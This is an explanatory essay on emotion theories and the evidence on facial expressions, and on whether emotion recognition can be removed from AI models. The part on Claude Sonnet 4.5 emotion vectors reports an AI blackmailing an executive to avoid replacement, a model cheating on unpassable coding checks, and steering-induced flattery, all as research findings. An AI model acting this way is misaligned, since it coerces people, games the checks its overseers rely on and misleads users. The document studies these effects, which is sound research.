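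Barrett thinks of an emotion category as a population of varied instances. Siegel and colleagues, who include Barrett, borrow the idea from Darwin, who saw a species as a population of individuals that differ from one another rather than copies of an ideal type. Likewise, a person may cry, shout, freeze or laugh in anger, and each makes different demands on the heart and muscles. On this view, the variation helps people deal with different situations, and these episodes all count as anger because people group them for some purpose. In *Variation is the norm*, a note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, Barrett adds that this does not make emotions an illusion or bodily responses random.

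Some of Barrett's critics do not follow Ekman. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) objects that she relies too heavily on signals from inside the body and neglects rewards and punishments. It defends a theory in which rewards and punishments produce emotions, which give a person goals to act on.

Appraisal theories, as Mestas Hernández and Gordillo León (2025) summarise them, propose that an emotion depends on how the person evaluates the situation. For example, an agent who loses a customer may feel guilty if she blames herself and angry if she blames the company's software. Dimensional theories describe feelings by their position on continuous scales, usually valence and arousal, which some emotion software reports. In these theories, "anger" is a rough name for a range of unpleasant, agitated feelings, and fear lies close to it on the scales.

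The two main camps agree more than they appear to in their polemics. The online review *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* concludes that each refutes a view the other does not quite hold. Keltner and Cordaro agree with Barrett that no one set of facial movements accompanies every experience of an emotion. They disagree with her about how much people vary and whether a common core underlies the variation.

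### Three different claims

Companies and researchers often use evidence for one of these claims to support another:

- People share emotion concepts. They agree on what "angry" means and on what an angry face looks like.
- Faces reliably show emotions. Someone who sees a person's face can tell what that person feels.
- Each emotion is a natural kind, meaning a category that exists in nature however people choose to sort things, as gold does.

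Any of these claims could be true without the others. Everyone in a country may agree that a thumbs-up means approval, even though nobody is born knowing this and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to things they dislike. Fear could be a distinct biological state even if most frightened people's faces didn't show it. When Microsoft still sold emotion recognition, it said on its website that the emotions it detected were "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions" (quoted by Barrett and colleagues). Even if people in every culture matched the same words to the same photographs, that would not show that the software could tell what a customer's employees were feeling.

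*Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) finds a similar confusion in the research. It separates the faces people make when they feel an emotion, how accurately others read the emotion from the face, and how others respond to the face whatever the person feels. Most experiments have used posed faces. An actor who scowls for a photographer is probably not angry, so an experiment with such photographs can measure whether viewers agree with one another but not whether they are right about what the actor feels.

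### Whether people share emotion concepts

The evidence for shared concepts is strong in industrialised countries. Barrett and colleagues describe a 2002 meta-analysis that pooled 87 experiments with more than 22,000 participants from over 20 cultures. Viewers agreed strongly on the expected emotion when the person in the photograph came from their own culture, and moderately when the person came from another.

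However, 95% of these experiments used forced choice. A participant who sees a scowl and has to choose between happiness, fear, surprise, anger, sadness and disgust will probably choose anger. In a 1996 study that supplied stories about other states of mind, participants described scowling faces as "determined" or "puzzled". Forced choice can even produce agreement that made-up expressions show emotions the experimenters have invented. In free-labelling experiments, where people use their own words, agreement falls to between weak and moderate.

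Researchers on Keltner's side have tried to avoid the short list of answers. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, people in six countries imitated facial expressions and reported what their own faces meant to them. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these meanings from facial movements, regardless of the person's appearance and surroundings. They found 28 dimensions of expression with distinct meanings, and those meanings were 63% the same across the countries. This is better evidence of shared concepts than a choice between six words. It also suggests that the six classic emotions cover only part of what people see in faces.

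The hardest test is with people who have had little contact with Western culture. Carlos Crivelli and colleagues showed people in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, Ekman's photographs of the Fore going about their lives. The islanders first described the photographs in their own words, then chose from nine emotion words. With both methods, they matched Ekman's labels no more often than chance would predict. In related studies, the islanders saw the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fearful as a threat to attack.

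Maria Gendron and colleagues asked Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania to describe posed faces in their own words. The Hadza called 44% of smiling faces happy and 65% of scowling faces angry, well above chance, but they also often used "anger" for frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces. When they had to choose which of two faces matched a story, they did better than chance if one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant. Participants who had been to school or spoke Swahili did better. Studies of the Himba in Namibia also found that participants could tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones.

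Some of these participants did not see faces as evidence of feelings. According to Barrett and colleagues, Himba and Hadza participants were more likely than Westerners to assume that nobody can know another person's mind. They might describe a gasping face as just "looking". The early New Guinea studies could have missed this. Richard Sorenson, who worked on them, reported that when participants gave a description such as "she is just looking", the researchers asked them for an emotion word instead.

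Basic emotion theorists can reply that cultures modify a common set of expressions, much as regions speak a language with different accents. Some later studies of isolated groups support them. In one from 2008, participants matched faces to all the expected words more often than chance, but the results ranged from strong for happiness to weak for anger and fear, which is more variation than the comparison to accents implies.

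Languages also divide up emotions differently. Some have words with no English equivalent, such as *gigil*, the urge to squeeze something cute. One team grouped the emotion words that researchers commonly use into eight categories for British participants and twelve for Chinese ones. Participants in both countries then judged thousands of computer-generated faces. The team could summarise the results in four broad patterns, but at a finer level it found 62 distinct sets of facial movements.

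There is therefore good evidence that people share some emotion concepts. People in large, connected societies mostly agree on what an angry or happy face looks like, and almost everyone researchers have tested can tell a pleasant face from an unpleasant one. There is much less evidence that all humans share the same six concepts, or the same 28.

### Whether faces reliably show emotions

The 2019 review is the most thorough attempt to find out whether a face shows what a person feels. Barrett and colleagues emphasise that they were testing a popular belief about faces and not Ekman's whole theory. They ask that a facial expression meet four conditions before anyone treats it as a sign of an emotion:

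1. Reliability: people with the emotion usually make the face.
2. Specificity: people without the emotion rarely make it.
3. Generalisability: the first two conditions hold across studies, cultures and situations.
4. Validity: the person really has the emotion, according to some independent measure.

Barrett and colleagues follow earlier researchers, including Ekman, in counting reliability or specificity of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

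Someone who reads emotions from faces needs more than reliability. If a supervisor sees an agent scowl, he wants to know the probability that she is angry, given the scowl. Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability theory, gives the answer:

p(anger | scowl) = p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) / p(scowl)

The first term on the right is reliability, which Barrett puts at about 25% in a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. The other figures here are invented. Suppose a camera checks an agent's face 10,000 times. She is angry in 500 of those checks, and she scowls in 5% of the others, perhaps because she is concentrating. She will scowl 125 times in anger and 475 times for other reasons. Only 21% of her scowls indicate anger, so a supervisor who assumes that a scowl means anger will be wrong about four times out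 of five.

If she scowls on only 0.5% of the other occasions, she scowls about 48 times without anger, and 72% of all her scowls indicate anger. The camera still misses three quarters of her angry moments, but it is usually right when it flags one. Specificity therefore matters as much as reliability, but researchers know little about it because most studies do not report how often people make the face without feeling the emotion.

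There is much better evidence on reliability. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined studies that measured both people's emotions and their facial movements. In studies where trained coders looked for the complete predicted expression, it accompanied the emotion only 13% of the time on average. When they also counted partial expressions, the figure rose to 23%. The average correlation between the intensity of the emotion and the intensity of the expression was 0.30, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

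A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It notes that the association is 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects found in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. It also argues that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out some relevant studies, including those that follow the same person through several emotions, and that including them would have made the association stronger.

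The reply is right that the association is real and fairly large for psychology. But judging an individual requires a much stronger association than showing that two things are related. A correlation of 0.30 means that differences in the reported emotion account for about 9% of the differences in expression (0.30 squared). The remaining 91% comes from other sources, such as the situation, the person's habits and measurement error. By the standards that Ekman helped to set, 23% is weak evidence of reliability, and 13% is too low to count even as weak evidence.

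The objection about following the same person has some merit. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis matches, found that the correlation between felt and expressed emotion within each player was 0.58 for positive emotions after won points and 0.64 for negative ones after lost points. Both are much higher than the 0.30 average. After a won point, each one-step increase in how positive the player felt roughly doubled the odds that two coders would both see a positive expression. But these results cover only positive and negative feelings, and would not help anyone distinguish anger from sadness or disappointment.

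Even strong feelings do not always produce the expected facial expression. Many psychologists regard the "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as the sign of real happiness. In two studies of judo, only 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other showed it. Interaction with the audience predicted the smile better than the winner's reported happiness did, which suggests that the smile was at least partly a message to other people. Other research has found that people can fake it.

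Very expressive faces can also mislead. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett uses a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Serena's expression takes on a different meaning once the viewer sees the full photograph and realises that she is triumphant.

Cowen and Keltner's strongest evidence comes from 6 million videos from 144 countries, which they and colleagues at Google analysed with neural networks in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2020). They looked at 16 types of facial expression and thousands of contexts, such as weddings and sporting competitions. Each expression occurred more often in some contexts than in others, and these associations were 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. According to a University of California news story by Anwar, Keltner considers this support for Darwin's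 view that humans everywhere express emotion in their faces.

The study is an impressive answer to the criticism that research on expressions depends on posed photographs and small samples. Its results are hard to explain if facial movements have no consistent meaning across cultures. But the researchers did not measure what anyone in the videos felt. A wedding guest may smile because she is happy, being polite or being filmed, and all three would strengthen the association between smiles and weddings. The network also learned its categories of expression from human raters, so their ideas about faces influenced what it could detect.

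*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* comes closer to measuring feelings. It analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished between the emotional experiences people had. So the face carries information about more than pleasure and displeasure. But finding such patterns across tens of thousands of videos does not show that one person's anger can be read from one scowl.

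People also express an emotion differently when they pose it. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, Japanese participants could produce all the predicted faces when they copied photographs. When they responded to a written scenario instead, only happiness and surprise clearly matched the predictions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found that actors also varied in how they portrayed emotional states. Basic emotion theorists attribute such differences to culture, self-control or measurement error. They may be right about the causes, but someone who sees only the face cannot separate the emotion from these influences.

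Facial movements therefore give some evidence of what people feel. A smile makes it more likely that someone is happy, and knowing the person and the situation can strengthen that evidence. But there is little good evidence that a face alone reliably reveals a particular emotion. Dawel and colleagues (2025) also argue that researchers need to study more spontaneous and natural expressions, so estimates of reliability may still change.

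### Whether each emotion is a natural kind

If emotions are natural kinds, scientists might find a signature for each one inside the body even if faces are unreliable. To look for the signature of fear, they first need to know when somebody is afraid. They can ask the person, ask observers, or assume that a snake or an electric shock causes fear. All three methods depend on human judgment, and people make these judgments using the emotion concepts whose biological basis is in dispute. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this circularity limits all research on the question, including the studies that support their own view.

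Individual experiments have found promising differences between emotions. In 1990 Robert Levenson, Ekman and Friesen published measurements of 41 people. According to Siegel and colleagues' figures, heart rate rose clearly in anger and fear (effect sizes of 0.86 and 0.91) but hardly at all in disgust (0.07). Skin temperature rose in anger (0.47) and fell slightly in fear (−0.10), so the two measures together could distinguish all three emotions. But in a 1992 study of 46 people by the same researchers and Karl Heider, the effects on heart rate were only 0.28 for anger and 0.16 for fear. Disgust still had the smallest effect, at 0.03.

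Siegel and colleagues combined 202 laboratory studies that measured heart rate, blood pressure, breathing, sweating and similar responses while adults experienced an emotion. On average, emotions affected the body, and 59.4% of the bodily variables increased across the emotion categories. But the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, even when the researchers used a classifier to search for combinations of measures. Results for the same emotion also differed considerably between studies, and the method used to produce the emotion, such as showing films or asking people to imagine a scene, explained little of that variation.

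Levenson argues that such laboratory methods may be too weak. Looking at a photograph of a snake is not much like meeting one, and a clear fingerprint might appear only when the emotion is strong. The reply is reasonable because ethical rules stop researchers from terrifying participants. But it means that decades of laboratory studies provide little positive evidence for fingerprints, and supporters have to hope for better results from measurements in everyday life.

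Siegel and colleagues complain that their opponents can always dismiss variation as noise, so no result counts against basic emotion theory. Their own theory has a similar weakness. It predicts that bodily responses will vary, but crude instruments and badly designed experiments would also produce variation. To confirm the theory, researchers would have to show that the variation follows the demands of the situation, for instance that people who freeze in anger have one bodily pattern and people who shout have another. Barrett and colleagues admit that current measures may not be sensitive enough, and recommend recording the same individuals in many situations to find out.

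Brain scans have not settled the question either. Researchers once hoped to find fear in the amygdala and disgust in the insula, two small brain regions. According to *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015), both regions are involved in these emotions, but neither is necessary or sufficient for them. That study looked instead for patterns of activity across many regions. According to *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* (2017), an earlier analysis from Barrett's camp found that every area active in one emotion was also active in at least one other. Later teams found patterns for anger, sadness and other emotions, but Barrett and colleagues object that the patterns differ from study to study.

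Nobody has found a bodily or neural signature that consistently identifies an emotion across people and situations, so the claim that each emotion is a natural kind is unproven. The lack of such signatures counts against classic basic emotion theory, which predicted them. It counts less against the version with many categories and blurred boundaries, and it does not prove that emotions are constructed from concepts.

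A successful classifier would not prove that emotions are natural kinds. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020) describes how researchers choose categories such as anger and fear, select films or stories that typically evoke them, and train a program to tell the resulting brain recordings apart. If the program succeeds, the researchers may claim to have found the signature of anger. But they sorted the recordings by emotion before training began. A program could learn to separate them even if anger were only a category people found useful, just as it could learn to tell photographs of weeds from photographs of garden flowers, although "weed" is not a biological category.

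## What exactly would be removed

If anger is only a category that people find useful, a developer who promises to remove anger recognition may be promising something impossible. The argument has three steps:

1. To remove an ability from a model, a developer needs a definite target. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the ability has gone.
2. Emotion categories have no fixed signature. No facial movement, tone of voice or bodily response occurs in every case of anger and only in anger.
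3. So there is nothing definite to remove.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even though the evidence on faces and bodies supports the second step fairly well. The target can be the software's skill at predicting the label an annotator would choose, rather than anger itself. A developer can measure that skill without knowing what anger is, by running the model on a thousand clips that annotators have labelled and counting how often it agrees with them. If there are four equally common labels, a model that has lost the skill should agree about a quarter of the time. Spam has no fixed signature either, and people disagree about what counts as spam, but email companies can still measure how well a filter catches it.

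A defender of the argument can reply that this only moves the problem to the choice of labels. The developer's test covers only the words she thought to include, but neither law limits emotions to a fixed list. The European Commission reads the EU ban as covering students' interest and attention, so boredom would presumably count too. A developer could remove the six basic emotions and pass her own test, and a supervisor could still ask whether an agent sounds frustrated or disengaged, or how positive the agent sounds on a scale from 0 to 10.

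This objection is weaker than the original one because it suggests that any chosen target will be incomplete, not that there is no target. How much this matters depends on whether a model that has lost six labels can still predict the others, which depends on how models encode emotion.

### Four possible targets

People who talk about removing emotion recognition may have any of four things in mind:

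| Target | Example in the call centre | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| The felt state | The agent's anger | None possible: the anger is in the agent, not the software |
| The expression | Her raised voice | The model no longer detects raised voices, which the EU ban allows it to do |
| The concept | The model's knowledge of what anger is and how angry people behave | The model can no longer explain a quarrel in a novel, which neither law forbids |
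| The attribution | The output "this agent is angry" | The forbidden output stops, along with lawful ones about customers |

Both laws target the attribution of emotions to people. To attribute anger to an agent, a model has to connect evidence such as the sound of her voice with the concept of anger. In principle, a developer could remove that connection while preserving the model's ability to detect a raised voice and to interpret quarrels in novels. This would be the most precise form of removal for the EU ban, which covers only inference from biometric data. It would be less complete for the California law, because a model might also infer an agent's mood from her messages.

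Training a model to refuse also targets attribution, but the model keeps the capability, so a customer who gets around the refusal can use all of it.

### Wrong answers still count

The laws forbid inferring a worker's emotions whether or not the inference is correct. But removal is usually measured by accuracy, and an inaccurate model can still label people's emotions.

In an invented example, a company scores 1,000 of its agents' calls, and annotators would label the agent angry in 50 of them. A working classifier flags 30 of those 50 and wrongly flags 38 of the other 950. The developer then damages the model until it picks one of four labels at random. It now flags about 250 calls, roughly 237 of them wrongly. The developer can truthfully report that accuracy has fallen to chance, but the model wrongly flags about six times as many calls as before.

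A damaged model may not attribute emotions to anyone. If it gives each of the four labels a probability of 25%, a product that raises an alert only above 60% will raise none. A model that always answers "neutral" also attributes no emotion. But a general-purpose model asked to rate an agent's irritation from 0 to 10 may well give a number, perhaps with a plausible explanation, and the supervisor cannot tell that it is a guess. A test of removal therefore has to measure both how often the model attributes an emotion to someone and how often it is right. Access Now described people being harmed by a label whether or not it is accurate. To prevent that harm, the developer would also need to make the model give no answer.

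A broken product that assigns emotion labels at random would probably still fall under the EU ban, even if its vendor argued that a random label is not an inference. The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose and does not require it to succeed.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed study of how a general-purpose model encodes emotion is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026), in which the AI company Anthropic examined its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study used text, not voices or faces, so it is direct evidence about the model's emotion concepts but only indirect evidence about inferring emotions from biometric data.

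The researchers started with 171 emotion words, including "bored" and "frustrated". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a traveller who misses an important event because of a delayed flight. It wrote 205,200 stories in total. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the feeling through what the character did, said and thought.

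The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its representation of each token, meaning a word or piece of a word. Each representation can be pictured as a point in a space with a great many dimensions. They averaged these points over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which time the emotion should be apparent, and then over all the stories for the same emotion. The "emotion vector" for emotion *e* is

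v_e = m_e − m

where m_e is the average for stories about *e* and *m* is the average across all the emotions. The vector points from the typical story towards stories about *e*. To reduce the influence of topic and style, the researchers also ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the directions in which its representations varied most, and removed those directions from every emotion vector. They removed enough of them to account for half the variation in the neutral dialogues.

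The resulting vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In one prompt, a user says he feels great because Tylenol, a painkiller, has taken away all his pain, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active in the model's later layers (layers are the successive steps in which it processes text). The user had expressed no fear, so here the vector reflected how alarming the situation was rather than how he felt.

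*Valence and arousal.* The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors differ most. The first direction accounted for about 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for about 15% and separated serene and reflective emotions from angry and playful ones. In an earlier study, people had rated the valence and arousal of 45 of the emotions. The emotions' positions on the first direction correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and their positions on the second correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.66. Similar emotions also formed groups, including one with anger, hostility and frustration.

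Claude seems to encode its own character's emotions with the same machinery it uses for everyone else's. The researchers had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with an emotion assigned to each speaker at random. They found one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever was speaking and another for the emotion of the other party. The two sets were nearly perpendicular, although the emotions were arranged in much the same way within each. Neither set was specific to the human or the assistant, and the results were very similar when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". The researchers could not rule out that they had missed a separate representation of the character's own emotions.

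A developer who erased the vectors from the stories might leave those for the other party largely intact, because the story vectors resemble those for the current speaker. And if the model doesn't encode the assistant's emotions separately, the developer cannot easily delete what the model uses to recognize a worker's emotions without also deleting what shapes its own replies.

The researchers also looked for a probe that would track a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, even when the speaker hid it. In test dialogues, their probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, while guessing would be right about 7% of the time. But when they applied it to ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so they suspected it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. A developer who used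 such a probe to check whether emotion recognition had been removed could be misled about what the model still encodes.

The researchers used steering to test whether the vectors influence the model's behaviour. They added the vectors to the model's representations, or subtracted them, while it ran, and expressed the steering strength as a fraction of the representations' typical size.

In one test, the model plays a company's email assistant. The scenario reveals that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an earlier version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. The researchers used that version because the final one recognised the test too often to attempt blackmail. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate"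 or adding "calm" reduced the rate to zero.

In another test, the model had to write programs that passed checks no honest solution could satisfy. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted "desperate" at a strength of 0.1, and about 70% of the time when they added it. "Calm" had the opposite effect, with the model cheating about 65% of the time when they subtracted it and 10% when they added it. In one example with "desperate" added, the model cheated even though nothing it wrote sounded desperate.

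Steering also changed the model's stated preferences. The researchers had it choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, then rated each activity with the Elo system, which ranks chess players by their results against each other. Steering with "blissful" while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that were most active for preferred activities also tended to raise preferences most (a correlation of 0.85). Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to flatter and agree with users, while subtracting these vectors made it harsher.

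Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply that the model feels anything.

### Replications on open models

Anthropic did not release its code or its stories, so other researchers had to reconstruct them. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed the original method most closely, using a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) studied two smaller models, and *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) studied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Gemotions*, an informal project, used Google's Gemma 4 31B.

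| Study | Model | Correlation with human valence ratings | Correlation with human arousal ratings | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 | Blackmail from 0% to 72% (22% unsteered) |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 | Not tested |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.76 at best | 0.17 or 0.45 at best, depending on the stories | Not tested |
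| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 at best | 0.21 or 0.41 at best, depending on the stories | Not tested |
| Hong | Llama 3.1 8B | Not tested | Not tested | Preferences moved slightly, in the opposite direction |
| *Gemotions* | Gemma 4 31B | Not given, but valence is the main direction | Second direction does not clearly match arousal | Blackmail from 82% to 91% (86% unsteered) |

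The valence result holds up well across models from different developers, but the arousal result is less secure. Although Hollowell's arousal figure matches Anthropic's, he does not count the result as replicated because it disappeared when he analysed only the 45 emotions with human ratings and was unstable in earlier layers. In van der Ben and colleagues' study, the arousal result depended heavily on which model had written the stories.

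Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the direction representing valence changed from layer to layer, so a developer who erased it at one layer could not assume that the same direction represented valence at the next.

The steering results have not replicated nearly as well. Hong found that Llama's vectors matched the right emotion in 9 of 12 short scenarios, and that most of them correlated with the model's preferences. But steering towards positive emotions tended to lower the ratings of activities, while steering towards negative ones tended to raise them. The effects were also tiny, at −4.6 points for "content" and +0.7 for "hostile". Hong attributes the lower ratings to positive steering making Llama reject unsafe and unpleasant activities so strongly that the average fell. He also steered at only one layer, whereas Anthropic used several, and this may have weakened the effect.

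In *Gemotions*, blackmail rates under steering differed from the unsteered rate in the expected direction, but by no more than five percentage points in any condition. *Gemotions* presents these results as evidence that the vectors influence behaviour, but with 100 trials per condition, differences this small could easily be chance. The large effects in Claude may therefore be specific to that model, or to details of Anthropic's method that others had to guess.

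### What survives if six labels go

Suppose the developer who removes six labels also erases the directions for the six basic emotions from a model's representations. The effect on "frustrated" depends partly on how much its vector overlaps with those six.

Researchers measure this overlap by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the developer erases one direction, a vector with cosine *c* to it keeps this fraction of its length:

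√(1 − c²)

*Gemotions* reports a cosine of 0.957 between its vectors for "angry" and "mad", so erasing the "angry" direction would leave only 29% of the "mad" vector's length. If the cosine were 0.6, 80% would remain. Even 29% may be enough to detect "mad", because a probe can amplify a weak signal unless other variation obscures it.

In Claude's vectors, frustration is in the same group as anger, so erasing anger would probably weaken "frustrated" without eliminating it. "Disengaged" is not among the 171 words, and the closest words are probably "bored", "indifferent" and "listless". When Hollowell repeated his analysis, "bored" was among the emotions that switched groups most often, which suggests that it does not belong firmly to any one group. Erasing six basic emotions would probably leave much of "bored" in place. These are predictions from the geometry of the vectors, and a developer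 would have to test them on the finished model.

There is a more direct test for the valence score. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) found directions for eight emotions (joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust) in two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They erased all eight at one layer and asked the models whether texts were positive or negative. Guessing would be right half the time. Depending on the model and how the researchers calculated the directions, accuracy on tweets fell from about 87% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy on sentences from film reviews was between 87% and 91%, compared with about 90% before.

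So the models lost eight emotions at that layer but could still tell positive texts from negative ones. One likely reason is that the eight directions together captured only 41% to 67% of the direction that separated the two kinds of text. The models were small, the researchers intervened at only one layer, and judging that a film review is positive is not the same as judging that an agent is in a good mood. Still, the result suggests that removing a few emotion labels may not remove a valence score.

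Removing a few labels also leaves the other emotion vectors, which carry valence too. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes a regression trained to predict human ratings of emotions from such vectors. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

The developer could also erase valence and test hundreds of emotion words instead of six. This would close many of the gaps, but it would damage the model's ability to tell a good film review from a bad one, a use that neither law restricts. The incoherence argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. A developer can define a target and measure whether she has removed it, but she has to decide for herself where emotion ends, because nothing in the model marks that boundary. If she draws it narrowly, a supervisor can ask for a neighbouring word instead, while drawing it broadly removes lawful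 uses too.

### Natural kinds and side effects

Claude has a fairly consistent vector for fear, although researchers have failed to find a consistent signature of fear in people. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that a consistent fear vector looks like something the model has learned about the meaning of fear, whereas human fear produces different patterns in the brain from one person and occasion to the next.

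A language model learns from human writing, which is full of human emotion concepts. A model trained on enough horoscopes could likewise develop a distinct vector for each star sign, but this would only show that astrologers describe the signs consistently, not that the signs are natural kinds. As in the brain studies, the researchers also sorted their material by emotion beforehand, so the method was bound to produce a vector for each emotion word.

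Hollowell's results support this explanation. Before a model processes a text, it looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token. Hollowell built emotion vectors from these lists alone and found that much of the structure was already there. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and the correlation with human valence ratings was 0.48. So part of what looks like a psychology of emotion is in the model's stored information about individual words. Sofroniew and colleagues find the geometry unsurprising, and note that learning emotion concepts from culture and language resembles the theory of constructed emotion in some respects.

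If the vectors influence what a model does, deleting them would probably have side effects. This is an inference, because Anthropic's researchers added and subtracted fixed amounts of the vectors rather than erasing them. But when they subtracted "calm", the model blackmailed and cheated more often, and when they subtracted "loving", it became harsher. They also warn that a model with all its negative emotion representations suppressed might fail to recognise situations that really are concerning. For example, if the model uses its fear vectors to register that the dose in the Tylenol prompt is dangerous, a developer who deleted those vectors to protect call-centre agents might make it slower to warn a user about an overdose.

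Evidence from other models suggests the damage could be modest. The steering effects in Llama and Gemma were small. Khan and colleagues compared erasing emotion directions with making equally large changes in random directions. On tweets, erasing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by only about one to two and a half percentage points more than the random changes did, and on film reviews they found no reliable difference. However, they tested only whether small models could sort texts into positive and negative, so their results are weak evidence of how a large model would treat a user in danger.

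## Removing emotion from systems that read faces and voices

A vendor that sells only a mood score can remove emotion recognition by withdrawing the product. Removal is harder in a system that needs faces or voices for another purpose. The camera that opens the office door and the software that transcribes calls both receive the signals a classifier would use to guess an employee's mood. Researchers have tried to filter out those signals during training, in a finished model's representations, and in the recording before any model receives it.

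### Training a face system to ignore expression

Peña and colleagues found traces of expression in a face recognition network trained on about 3 million photographs of more than 9,000 people. The traces were spread widely through the network's representations. When the researchers kept only a random tenth of the numbers in each representation, a classifier could still identify the emotion about 70% of the time. A developer therefore cannot remove expression by deleting a few numbers.

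Their more successful method, SensitiveNets, leaves the original network as it is and adds a small second network that converts each representation into a "blinded" one. In training, the small network receives three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. It learns to minimise this quantity:

L = L_triplet + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃

The first term is low when the two photographs of the same person end up close together and far from the third, so it preserves identity. The other three terms, one for each photograph, penalise emotion:

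Δ = log(1 + |0.9 − P(neutral)|)

P(neutral) is the probability that an emotion classifier assigns to a neutral expression when given the blinded representation. For a smiling face, the penalty is 0.59 if P(neutral) is 10%, 0.34 if it is 50%, and zero if it is 90%. The small network therefore learns to make every face look neutral to the classifier.

The small network could achieve this by leaving the expression in a form that this particular classifier had not learned to detect. To prevent this, Peña and colleagues adjusted the small network, retrained the classifier on the new blinded representations so that it could learn to detect any expression that remained, and then adjusted the small network again. Engineers call this adversarial training because each model is trained against the other.

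The emotion classifier used 1,380 photographs from the CFEE collection, which show 230 people each making six expressions: neutral, happy, sad, disgusted, angry and surprised. The photographs used to preserve identity came from DiveFace, a collection covering 24,000 people, balanced by gender and across three ethnic groups.

They also tried a second method, Learning not to Learn, which retrains the face network itself. Its penalty is the mutual information between the representation and the emotion, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other. After each method, they trained new classifiers on the altered representations and measured their accuracy:

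| Task | Original | After SensitiveNets | After Learning not to Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 96.8% | 96.3% | 59.4% |
| Gender | 99.2% | 98.9% | 72.7% |
| Ethnicity | 98.8% | 98.6% | 67.4% |
| Emotion, using a neural network | 88.1% | 59.6% | 41.6% |
| Emotion, using a support vector machine | 88.1% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| Emotion, using a random forest | 77.4% | 58.3% | 44.7% |

SensitiveNets hardly affected the recognition of identity, gender or ethnicity, but how well it seemed to remove emotion depended on the classifier used to test it. The accuracy of a support vector machine, which in its basic form separates classes with a flat boundary, fell to 16.7%, the same as guessing among six expressions. A developer who tried only this classifier would have concluded that the emotion was completely removed, yet a neural network still identified the right expression 59.6% of the time.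 Learning not to Learn left less emotion behind, but it also made the system almost useless for recognising people, because its accuracy at deciding whether two photographs show the same person was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The design of the small network may partly explain the difference between classifiers. Its three layers are all linear, so together they amount to a single linear transformation, which can discard some directions in the representation but cannot remove information that lies in combinations of the directions it keeps.

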